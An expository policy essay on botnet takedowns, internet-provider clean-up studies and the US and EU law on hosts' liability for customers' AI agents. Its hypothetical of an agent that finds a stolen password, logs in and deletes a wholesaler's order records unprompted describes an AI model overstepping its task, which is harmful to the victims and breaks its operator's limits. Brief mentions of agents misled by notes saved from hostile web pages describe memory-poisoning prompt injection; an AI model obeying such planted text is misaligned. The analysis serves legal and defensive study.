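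On 30 June 2014 Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domain names. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports Microsoft's claim that criminals had used the service to infect more than 7.4 million Windows users. Microsoft planned for its own name servers to answer requests for legitimate customers' names and ignore requests for names the malware used. This filtering failed almost at once. The Register (2014) reported that Microsoft had disabled up to four million systems. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) counted nearly five million names that stopped working and 1.8 million unreachable customer websites and devices. The last users came back online after nearly a week.

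The seizure hurt the malware operators, and EFF, a digital-rights group, acknowledged that the internet was better off without the two botnets. But EFF objected to the legal theory and to the lack of warning for No-IP and its users. No-IP complained that Microsoft had gone to court instead of reporting the abusive names to the company. In the settlement a few days later, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks, which runs No-IP, had not knowingly taken part in the malware operations.

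Secrecy had been necessary against Rustock, since a warning to the hosts might have reached the controllers. The case for secrecy was weaker with No-IP, a legitimate company that had an abuse desk and could have switched off individual names without affecting anyone else's. Microsoft might have answered that criminals would register new names, which the free service allowed. But an outsider who takes over a shared system has to run it as well as its owner did, for every customer, from the start.

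The DNSChanger case had involved a more careful handover. That malware made infected computers look up domain names on servers run by criminals, so seizing those servers without replacing them would have cut victims off from most of the internet. An American court had the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium run clean replacements from November 2011 to July 2012. M3AAWG credits the arrangement with giving millions of users notice of the infection and time to repair their machines.

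### What came back after Emotet and Operation Endgame

Police went further in January 2021 against Emotet, a botnet that sold other criminals access to infected computers. Authorities in eight countries took over several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to servers under police control. They then used the botnet's own update channel to send those machines a file, made by German police, that removed Emotet on 25 April. Police thus changed software on private computers without asking the owners.

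Emotet returned that November. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers TrickBot had already infected, so Emotet's operators did not need their old machines. The clean-up file had removed only Emotet, leaving any other malware on the machine and the weakness that had let Emotet in.

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have carried out rounds of takedowns called Operation Endgame, mainly targeting malware that gives ransomware gangs access to networks. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* lists the rounds. In May 2025 police took down some 300 servers and 650 domain names, partly to hit successors of groups they had disrupted the year before, and that November they took down 1,025 servers. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that the June 2026 round took down 326 servers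 and 142 domain names.

Several targets recovered in about half a year. DanaBot, which steals bank details, reappeared with new command servers in November 2025, six months after police disrupted it (Paganini, 2025, *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*). StealC, which steals passwords, lost its servers in June 2026, and its operators had rebuilt the network by the autumn. German investigators traced the new servers to Virtualine, a bulletproof host that the FBI had seized in October (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). Police took down 102 StealC servers in November, as part of a round that removed 235 servers and 257 domain names in total (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). They made no arrests in that round.

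Stopping a password-stealing program for six months helps protect the people whose passwords it would have stolen. Seized servers can also provide evidence. A customer database from the 2024 round led police to people who had bought access to infected computers, and several were arrested or had their homes searched. But police have had to act against StealC twice in five months, and its operators are apparently free to try again.

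The latest rounds also included large-scale repairs of hacked websites. SocGholish spread through sites that offered visitors a fake browser update. In June Dutch police removed the malware and its hidden entry points from 14,971 of these sites, many of them belonging to restaurants and car repair shops, and told the owners to change their passwords. They had also found leaked login details for 1.4 million websites. A clean-up in November covered another 681 sites, which spread the malware Gootloader. These sites run on rented servers, so their hosts could in principle have found and cleaned them first.

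### Conficker: a botnet with no one in charge

Conficker shows what happens to infected machines after a takedown works and the controllers give up. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009.

Like Srizbi, Conficker generated domain names from a formula, trying 250 new ones every day under eight endings such as .com and .org. FireEye had run out of money registering Srizbi's names on its own. Against Conficker, Microsoft formed the Conficker Working Group with security companies, researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. The registries that run the endings also joined, and a registry can block a name without paying for it. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker,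 part 2* (2009), the group registered as many names as it could and pointed them at six sinkholes, servers that record each connection from an infected computer but send it no commands.

The controllers responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, starting on 1 April 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). At an ordinary price of, say, $10 a name, buying them all would have cost $500,000 a day. The Conficker Working Group (2010) had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries. Most of the endings belonged to individual countries, whose registries generally have no contract with ICANN, and SecurityWeek notes that local law sometimes hindered the blocking.

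It mostly worked, but small mistakes on two days in March let the controllers reach and update part of the botnet. In April those machines began displaying offers for a fake antivirus program priced at $50 to $100, which close to a million people bought. After that the controllers could no longer control the botnet. Nearly everyone interviewed for the group's own review considered this part of the effort a success, but the review listed the repair of infected computers as the biggest failure. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that more than five million computers still carried the worm at the start of 2011.

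Infections persisted partly because Conficker switched off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocked websites where owners might have found help. The takedown also gave owners less reason to act. An infected computer that receives no commands sends no spam and does not slow down, so its owner notices nothing and nobody complains.

### Fifty internet providers

An internet provider can link an infected computer's address to a customer's name and phone number. How useful this is depends on how many providers there are. To count them, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, used a spam trap, an internet domain that had never sent or received real mail. From 2005 to 2008 it received 63 billion messages and connections from 138 million addresses. Since botnets sent 80 to 90% of all spam, most of those addresses probably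 belonged to infected machines. The researchers then matched the addresses to 200 internet providers in 40 countries.

Between 63 and 69% of the addresses were in the networks of those 200 companies. The industry had somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 firms, but ten providers accounted for around 30% of the world total and fifty for over half. A government that wanted most infected machines cleaned could therefore begin with a few dozen large, well-known companies.

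Providers also had more control over infections than they might admit. The number of infected machines differed a hundredfold among providers of similar size, and more than tenfold even within one country. Large providers had slightly fewer infections per customer than small ones, and revenue per customer made no difference. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010), a summary of a later edition, adds that providers' performance stayed fairly stable while attacks changed quickly, which suggests that lasting habits within each company mattered more than luck.

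The counts are imperfect because one computer can appear under many addresses, and some providers block the channel that spam normally uses, which hides infected machines from the trap. Van Eeten and colleagues checked their results against spam volume and daily averages and found the same patterns. A more important limit here is that they studied companies that connect homes and offices, and deliberately left out hosting providers. They warn that other kinds of crime do thrive at the worst few providers, and give bulletproof hosting as the example. Fifty cooperative hosts might cover most agents but still miss those whose operators had sought out a host that doesn't cooperate.

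### Did the clean-up centres help?

Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to help clean infected machines. A typical centre collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers, offered the machines' owners free removal tools and sometimes ran a call centre. Germany's Botfrei, which the German internet industry association launched in 2010 with some government money, did all of this. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programmes of their own.

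Asghari and colleagues tested whether Conficker disappeared faster in such countries. They used sinkhole logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. To avoid counting one computer many times as its address changed, they took the average number of addresses seen in an hour, and then divided that average by the country's number of broadband subscribers. They fitted a curve to each country's data that grows to a peak and then declines by a constant percentage per week.

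In the median country, Conficker infections fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, about a tenth of the machines infected at the peak would still carry the worm five years later. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. Countries with clean-up centres were spread throughout this range, and their rates did not differ significantly from those of other countries (p = 0.54). Nearly a million machines remained infected at the end of the study period.

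The test compared so few centres that it could have missed a modest effect. The German organisers also told the researchers that much of their country's response to Conficker had come before the centre opened. A measure of digital development and the rate of software piracy together accounted for 78% of the variation between countries in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often switch off automatic updates. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than old versions of Windows did, so its victims were replacing their computers later than average, and few of them seem to have cleaned the old ones.

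Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said that internet providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have decided not to act on it because the botnet no longer did any harm. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake. They compared the Conficker addresses with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared addresses probably inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%. Machines that stay infected with an old worm for years are often vulnerable to newer malware too.

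### What makes a report work

National centres passed on data in bulk, while other researchers tested individual reports, many of them sent to web hosts. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) studied websites that the public had reported to StopBadware, a non-profit group, over two months in autumn 2011. They sent a detailed notice describing the infection for some sites, a brief notice for others, and nothing for the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Brief notices worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source had no additional effect.

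So a good report helps, but nearly half of the sites without one recovered in two weeks, and more than a third of the sites with one stayed infected. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes a later experiment on whether the sender's reputation affects how abuse desks respond. From December 2014 to February 2015, researchers sent 480 reports about infected websites as an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again raised the repair rate, but the researchers found no evidence that a reputable sender did.

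*Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) tracked over 28,000 malware URLs that StopBadware had shared with hosts that asked for them. The hosts cleaned up the reported pages, though old infections took much longer. The reports did less to change how hosts worked. Over the following years, some hosts became quicker at dealing with malware in general, while others became slower.

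Restricting a customer's connection can work far better than emailing them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and other household devices, at a medium-sized internet provider. Over 87% of such devices are in home broadband networks. When the provider restricted infected customers to a page explaining the problem, 92% had a clean connection within 14 days. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who received no notice. But restarting a device removes Mirai, and between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even when the provider sent no notice, so the restriction explains only part of the 92%.

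### Who pays for the repair

An internet provider that contacts a customer about an infection pays for the staff, the phone call and perhaps a second call if the removal tool fails. It may also lose a customer who resents being cut off. The benefit goes mostly to users of other providers, who would have received the spam or suffered the attack and who pay nothing for the clean-up. Economists call this an externality, and it explains why even a diligent, honest company can neglect clean-up.

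van Eeten and colleagues give an example of the gap. One provider with over four million customers was contacting about 1,000 of them a month. If 5% of its customers had infected machines, as researchers then estimated, that came to about 200,000. Even at 1% it would have been 40,000. Suppose a support case costs the company €15. Contacting those 40,000 customers once would then cost €600,000, and nobody would send it a cheque for the attacks that did not happen.

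A provider with many infected machines may be blacklisted, and customers whose email no longer arrives then call the support line. That gives the provider a reason to remove machines that send spam, but not silent ones like those infected with Conficker. In 2008, Ross Anderson and three other security economists proposed making providers pay damages if they did not respond promptly to requests to remove an infected machine. Paying for repairs is not always enough. The two North American providers that commented on Asghari's results had warned customers about Conficker, and both had relatively low infection peaks, but some customers ignored every notice and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

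### Agents with and without a controller

A criminal who runs agents on rented servers is harder to stop by seizing servers than Rustock's controllers were. Rustock's infected computers had the addresses of a few command servers, and when those servers went offline, the controllers could no longer reach the computers. An agent's operator who has kept a copy of the program can reinstall it at another host, so seizing several hosts' servers at once, as the marshals did in 2011, would achieve little. The operator's account with the model provider is more like a command server, but only if many agents share it and can't switch to another model.

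Thousands of agents may also misbehave without a controller. If their owners had all installed the same faulty extension, each agent would belong to a different customer, and there would be no central operator to raid. Defenders might still find a common point, such as the address from which the extension downloads its updates, and block it as the Conficker Working Group blocked domain names. That would stop new instructions from arriving, but agents already running would keep misbehaving, whereas a Conficker machine without orders mostly sat idle.

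Customers who are careless or unaware are more like Conficker's victims. They may have switched off an agent's approval prompts without understanding the consequences, or left the server open to strangers, as many users of the agent program OpenClaw did in 2026. A host can do more in these cases than an internet provider could in 2009, because it can lock the server at fault, and the customer will soon notice that the agent has stopped answering. The Mirai results suggest that a lock could get a response where an email would not. On a managed platform, the host may be able to install the fix itself.

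The cost of helping a customer is harder to justify, because DigitalOcean's smallest agent installation earns $12 a month and a half-hour support case could easily cost more than that. Disconnecting the server takes a few seconds. Internet providers had a reason to leave infected customers alone, and a host on thin margins has a reason either to ignore a complaint or to remove the customer without finding out what went wrong. If hosts remove customers this way, an innocent business could lose its server, much as No-IP's customers lost their hostnames.

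Even a willing host would have trouble writing the kind of notice that worked in Vasek and Moore's experiment. Their reports could describe malicious code on a particular web page, and anyone could later check whether the code was gone. A complaint about an agent rarely identifies the cause of the problem, which may be a note the agent saved after reading a hostile web page. If the customer restores the server from last week's backup, that may restore the note too.

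## When a US host answers for its customer: Cox v. Sony and related law

Hosts earn little by helping customers repair misbehaving agents, but they would have more reason to help if victims could sue them for ignoring complaints. American copyright owners sued internet providers on those grounds, and in 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion because it had kept serving accounts linked to music piracy. The Supreme Court overturned that result in March 2026. Its ruling covers only copyright, so the victim of an agent's break-in would have to rely on other laws, most of which also favour the host.

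### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing copyrighted songs and traces them to an internet address. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement over roughly two years, according to Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

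Cox said it dealt with the notices in steps. After the second notice about an account, it sent the subscriber a warning. After more notices, it suspended service until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices, Cox could close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Sony also pointed to statements by Cox employees who were frustrated with the notices and preferred to keep subscribers' money. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it.

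The jury found Cox liable on two grounds. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps another person infringe. Vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The jury awarded about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the vicarious claim because Cox had earned nothing directly from the piracy, and it ordered a new calculation of damages. But it upheld contributory liability, reasoning that a company is culpable enough if it supplies a service to people it knows will use it to infringe.

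The Supreme Court disagreed. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The file-sharing companies in the 2005 case *Grokster* had encouraged infringement by marketing their software to pirates. Sony itself won under the second test in 1984, when it was sued for selling the Betamax video recorder, because people also used the machine to record television programmes to watch later. Cox won because it had discouraged piracy and internet access has many lawful uses.

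A rented server has many lawful uses too. Under this test, a host could receive fifty well-documented notices about one customer, ignore them all and still avoid contributory liability. A bulletproof host that advertised to pirates would face more legal risk, because the advertisements would be evidence of intent.

Lower courts had often required much less. Their usual test made a provider liable if it knew of infringement and contributed materially to it, but the majority seems to have rejected that test, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* likewise concludes that only two theories of contributory infringement remain. Trial courts are still working out the details. Within three months of the decision, a handful had applied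 it, including in disputes involving the chipmaker NVIDIA and the social network X, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*.

### Section 512 and the reason to answer complaints

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave internet companies a reason to act on copyright complaints. It added Section 512 to US copyright law, creating "safe harbours" that free a company from liability for its customers' infringement if it meets certain conditions. One condition is a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not use this defence because a court had ruled in an earlier case that it did not qualify for the period at issue.

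A host that stores customers' files must also remove or block a file promptly after receiving a valid notice that identifies it. If the customer objects, the host restores the file 10 to 14 working days later unless the complainant sues. A complainant who knowingly misrepresents a file as infringing may owe damages. The section does not require hosts to monitor their customers.

Since *Cox*, hosts have needed this protection much less. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but argued that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete. A provider, she said, could now sell a connection without fear of liability to a customer who admits that a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule. Thomas answered that Congress had created a defence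 in section 512, not a new liability, and had specified that a company's failure to qualify should not count against its other defences.

The effect on hosts could be similar. An analysis in the National Law Review suggests that internet providers may reconsider what they spend on enforcement, and it extends the court's reasoning to cloud platforms and web hosts. Hosts still face some legal risk because the Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability, and a host has more power to supervise a server than Cox had to supervise a household's browsing. But a copyright owner would also have to show that the host profited directly from the infringement, which is difficult if every customer pays the same $12 a month.

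Section 512 fits an agent that copies a thousand e-books and publishes them from its server, because the publisher can identify the files and the host can remove them. It doesn't fit an agent that breaks into a computer or sends someone 200 threatening messages, because the victim usually has no copyrighted work to complain about and the host has no file it could remove to stop the agent.

### A complaint on Monday, a loss on Wednesday

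Suppose a small wholesaler discovers on Monday that a program on a rented server has logged in to its ordering system with a stolen password. The wholesaler sends the host the server's address, the exact times and an extract from its logs. The host's abuse desk opens a ticket but does nothing else. On Wednesday the program, an AI agent, deletes the order records, which costs the wholesaler $50,000. The operator rented the server under a false name, so the host is the only company the wholesaler can find.

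The most obvious federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets some victims of break-ins sue "the violator". The wholesaler would need to persuade a court that "the violator" includes a company that rented the intruder a server. In *Doe v. GTE Corporation* (2003), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit refused to extend a different federal law, on intercepted communications, to a web host that had allegedly aided the wrongdoers. He noted that federal courts normally don't hold helpers liable unless Congress has specified it. That leaves the wholesaler with state-law claims, mainly for aiding and abetting or negligence.

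#### Aiding and abetting

The leading recent case on aiding and abetting, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), arose from a terrorist attack. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State group (ISIS). One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, arguing that they had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

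The court started from a three-part test. Someone must have committed a wrongful act that caused injury, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in illegal activity, and it must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, courts consider:

- the nature of the act
- the amount of help
- whether the defendant was present
- its relationship with the wrongdoer
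- its state of mind
- how long the help lasted

The purpose is to find people who consciously took part in a wrong and wanted it to succeed. The social media companies had treated ISIS much as they treated everyone else. Not removing its accounts was "passive nonfeasance", or a failure to act, and the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illicit ends.

The wholesaler has a better case than that family. Its complaint identified one server and one ongoing intrusion, and the agent carried out the attack from that server. But the host gave the operator no special help and may not have cared whether the attack succeeded, and indifference was not enough for liability in *Taamneh*.

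Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox* describes another way to prove intent. Under the common law, a person who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow may count as having intended it. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox lacked such knowledge because the notices it received identified a connection but not which member of the household, or which neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had used it. A host knows which account rents a server, although an intruder might be controlling it. Even so, one report of a stolen password would hardly make the host certain that the agent would delete records two days later.

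Repeated complaints about the same attack would help the wholesaler. It would also help if the host had actively assisted the customer by moving it to a new address to avoid blacklists, as researchers said McColo did. Jackson stressed that the *Taamneh* ruling was "narrow in important respects" (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*) and that other facts might lead to other results. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests banks as a possible exception, since they know more about their customers than social networks do. A host that knew its customers as well as a bank does might therefore face more risk.

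With an agent, the host could also sometimes argue that nobody committed the wrong it supposedly aided. If the operator ordered the break-in, the operator committed the wrong. But if the operator only asked for a list of cheap suppliers, and the agent found the password and used it unprompted, the operator may have been careless without intending harm. The agent cannot commit a tort (a wrong for which a victim can sue) because it is not a legal person.

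#### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the wholesaler would have to prove that the host owed it a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, but not that the host wanted the attack to succeed. The duty would be hard to establish because American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, even when doing so would be easy.

*Doe v. GTE* is the closest precedent for a host. People hid cameras in the changing rooms of university sports teams and sold the videos online. The athletes sued GTE, which hosted some of the websites. GTE's contracts forbade illegal use and let it inspect sites, but the athletes alleged that it had a policy of never enforcing those terms. Some of its technical staff may have realised what the customer was selling. Easterbrook still found no duty under state law to investigate customers or cut them off, and the athletes could not cite a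 case from any jurisdiction that required a service provider to take reasonable care to protect third parties.

The athletes also relied on negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to an unfit driver. Easterbrook rejected the comparison because GTE had supplied "a service, not a chattel" (a movable object such as a car). Renting a whole physical server is closer to borrowing a car, although the machine never leaves the host's building.

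Some relationships do create a duty to protect. In *Drammeh v. Uber Technologies*, the Ninth Circuit predicted that Washington's courts would require Uber to take reasonable care when pairing its drivers with riders, because the drivers depended on the company and the company had control. A California court refused to hold Uber responsible when people posing as its drivers assaulted passengers, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Rideshare Operator Has No Duty to Protect Customers From Third Party Assaults* (2022). The wholesaler had no relationship with the host until it complained on Monday, so its claim looks weaker than the claims in either case. Both rulings predict or interpret state law, however, and another state's courts could decide differently.

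#### Section 230

Even if a state court recognised a duty, the host could invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating a provider of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so Cox could not use this defence. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) illustrates the distinction between carrying and publishing speech with a telephone company, which is not liable for callers' words, and a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Internet companies have claimed to be one or the other, depending on which suited them.

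Notice does not remove this protection. In the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), a man sued AOL for being too slow to remove defamatory messages a stranger had posted about him. The court ruled for AOL even though AOL had known about the messages. If the wholesaler had complained that an agent was posting lies about it, the host would very likely win on the same ground.

Another AOL case, *Green v. America Online* (Third Circuit, 2003), is the most like the wholesaler's break-in. John Green was in a chat room when another member sent him a "punter", a program that froze his computer. He lost five hours of work and claimed about $400 in damages. Green reported the sender, and AOL asked for more evidence. Green said he provided it and AOL did nothing effective. He argued that section 230 protected the exchange of knowledge, not an unseen signal that disables a machine.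 The judges disagreed, counting the program as "information" and treating AOL's failure to police its network as a publisher's decision.

If a court applied that reasoning to the wholesaler's case, the agent's login and deletion commands would also count as information, and the host would win. But courts might not extend *Green* that far. The punter travelled through a chat room AOL ran for its members, whereas the agent sent commands from a rented machine to somebody else's computer. A court could easily decide that a host who fails to switch off that machine isn't acting as a publisher.

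*Green* has also lost some support since. In a later decision about TikTok, quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis, the Third Circuit admitted that its new reading of section 230 "may be in tension with" *Green*. In *Doe v. GTE*, Easterbrook asked why a law meant to encourage companies to screen offensive material should protect those that did nothing. He offered narrower readings but did not have to choose one, because he had already found that GTE owed no duty.

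Another part of section 230 protects a provider that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. Courts might debate whether an agent's attack counts as "material", but a typical hosting contract also lets the host suspend the customer. On Monday, then, the host faced little legal risk whether it locked the server or ignored the complaint.

#### Companies further from the harm

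If the agent had worked through a website protected by Cloudflare, the wholesaler might have sued Cloudflare as well. Two wedding-dress companies sued Cloudflare for speeding up and protecting the websites of counterfeit shops that used the companies' copyrighted photographs. They sued because each time they got one shop shut down, another appeared.

A judge in the Northern District of California first let *Mon Cheri Bridals, LLC v. Cloudflare, Inc.* continue, accepting that a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and kept contributing materially to it. *Cox* has since undermined that theory. In 2021, the same judge ruled for Cloudflare. The plaintiffs had no evidence that faster websites led to significantly more infringement, and if Cloudflare had deleted its temporary copies of the photographs, visitors would still have seen the originals on the hosts' servers.

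The ruling helps hosts less than it helps Cloudflare, because a host can remove the photographs from the website by deleting the originals. A host can also stop an attack that an agent launches from its server. The judge added that Cloudflare might have been liable if its security service had made it harder to report infringement to the host, but Cloudflare told complainants who the host was and forwarded their complaints.

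### If the host supplied the agent or the model

If the customer had installed the agent with the host's one-click deployment, the wholesaler could challenge the host's design or configuration of the product as well as the host's silence after Monday. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that plaintiffs will argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. Plaintiffs and state attorneys general already make such arguments about chatbots, partly to avoid section 230.

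With an installation like DigitalOcean's, the host would point to the safe default settings, and the wholesaler would point to the instructions for switching them off. If the program is other people's open-source software, the host could also argue that it only passed on their product. American product-liability law covers injuries and damaged property better than purely financial losses, so the wholesaler might struggle to recover lost sales.

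The Seventh Circuit's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc.* (2023) suggests how much a supplier's liability can depend on its closeness to its customer. A trafficker had advertised a 13-year-old runaway on the website Backpage. She and her mother sued Salesforce, a business software company, alleging that it had designed software for Backpage, repeatedly consulted with Backpage's managers and helped the site grow. The court let the claim proceed and distinguished this tailored support from off-the-shelf products and from the web hosting in *Doe v. GTE*.

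A $12 installation that is identical for every customer looks like an off-the-shelf product. A host whose engineers spent months adapting agents for a customer that attacked other companies would look more like Salesforce. But the trafficking statute covers anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture they should have known was breaking the trafficking law, and the wholesaler has no equivalent statute. The Salesforce decision was also controversial. Goldman notes in *The 7th Circuit's Section 230 Jurisprudence's Impact on FOSTA Cases* that the panel was split, and calls the opinion "clearly wrong and garbled", although the full court declined to rehear the case.

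If the host also sold access to the model, its section 230 defence would be weaker. The harmful commands would come partly from a system the host operates, so they would be harder to attribute entirely to someone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* makes a similar point about generative AI, whose output depends on both the system's design and the user's input. A host that only resells another company's model could still blame that company.

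Selling model access can also give the host more knowledge. After Monday's complaint, it might be able to read the agent's plan to delete the records, which would make it harder for the host to claim that it could not have foreseen Wednesday's loss. Knowing the plan would not prove that the host wanted the loss, but a court that accepted Sotomayor's view of intent might find the evidence strong enough.

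Much of the new legal work on agents focuses more on the people who build or use them than on hosts. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) asks when developers and deployers should pay for harm they could not fully anticipate. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies five considerations that already matter in tort law: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task. In the wholesaler's case, these point mainly to the operator, who gave the agent its task and access. The host had physical control of the server throughout, but it could foresee the harm only after Monday.

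It can be hard to tell who controls an agent. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that control is spread over the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it, none of which users can inspect or change. That describes a finished consumer product better than an open-source agent on a rented server, where the customer can change everything except, often, the model. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) describe a Stanford white paper that argues against letting any of these parties escape responsibility just because the agent acted autonomously. If courts accept this, the wholesaler may have a good claim against the operator, but it would still have to find the operator.

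### Should a complaint create a duty?

The difficulty of finding the wrongdoer is a strong reason to make hosts answer for ignored complaints. In *Doe v. GTE*, the sellers of the hidden-camera videos never defended the case. The court ordered them to pay more than $500 million, but the athletes had little prospect of collecting it. The hosts were the remaining solvent defendants. A host can also lock a server within minutes of identifying it, while the wholesaler may have no other way to stop the agent before Wednesday.

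Liability could also affect which providers wrongdoers choose. IPWatchdog's *Cloudflare Tests Limits of Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2021), a commentary for copyright owners, suggests that pirate websites may flock to Cloudflare because it won't stop infringement without a court order. If so, a company that ignores complaints attracts the customers that stricter companies reject. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), the association of intellectual property lawyers had asked the Supreme Court to keep the material-contribution test, as Sotomayor also favored, which would have kept some of the pressure on providers to act.

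Outside copyright, Tran (2025) argues in a *Fordham Law Review* note that courts should give more weight to what a social media company knows about a danger when deciding whether it had to warn users. The same reasoning could favour the wholesaler, since the host knew about the intrusion and could contact the customer. But although the host knew the customer's account and the wholesaler's version of events after Monday, it might still not have known whether an agent, its operator or an intruder was using the password.

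That uncertainty is also the main argument against a duty. In *Zeran*, the judges warned that liability after notice would encourage providers to remove whatever anyone complained about, because they would risk a lawsuit only by leaving it up. Similarly, an airline that dislikes a price-comparison agent could report it as an attack, and a cautious host might shut down the server without investigating. If the host's customer resold the server's capacity, the shutdown could harm others too. Sotomayor noted in *Cox* that some of Cox's connections served hospitals, military bases and university housing.

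A broad duty could also be expensive for hosts. Techdirt's *Two Years Later, Judge Finally Realizes That A CDN Provider Is Not* estimates that asking a court to dismiss a case at the start may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and winning it after the exchange of evidence may cost millions, enough to destroy a small company even if the claim had no merit. Cloudflare's *In a win for the Internet, federal court rejects copyright infringement claim* adds that the potentially enormous damages under copyright law tempt plaintiffs to sue infrastructure companies. Amazon could absorb these costs more easily than a host with ten employees, so a broad duty might push customers towards the largest providers.

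A host can meet a duty to answer complaints without surveillance. But if it also had to ensure that the same customer never attacked anyone again, it would have a reason to inspect servers and traffic that it now leaves alone. European law tries to avoid this by exposing hosts to consequences once they are notified of illegal activity, while forbidding governments to require general monitoring.

A narrower duty might avoid several of these objections. After a documented report of an intrusion, the law could require a host to block traffic from the reported server to the complainant's systems while the host waits for the customer's reply. If the complaint were false, an innocent customer would lose access to one company rather than lose the whole server. The complainant could often block the server's address without help, but the host's block would still work if the customer switched to another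 of the host's addresses. The block would not protect the agent's next victim, and an agent could get around it by routing its traffic through another host.

Judges are unlikely to create even this duty on their own after *Taamneh* and *Doe v. GTE*. Easterbrook wrote that Congress was free to make web hosts withhold services from criminals. He also cited "dram shop" laws as an example of how states have changed the usual rule about strangers. These laws can make a bar pay for injuries caused by a customer it served too much alcohol.

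## The European rules: notice, action and no general monitoring

The European Union has legislated on what a host must do when someone complains about a customer, a question Easterbrook left to Congress. The main rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation that has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. It binds companies outside the Union that seek customers there, so American hosts must follow it for their European business. A host is not liable for what its customers store unless it learns of something illegal and fails to act quickly. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for web pages, posts and files, and it is often unclear how they apply to agents.

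### How a host loses its exemption

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal activity or content it does not know about. A host that finds out must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it knew facts that made the illegality apparent. Knowing in general that criminals rent servers is not enough to remove the protection. A complaint gives a host knowledge if a diligent host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the activity was illegal.

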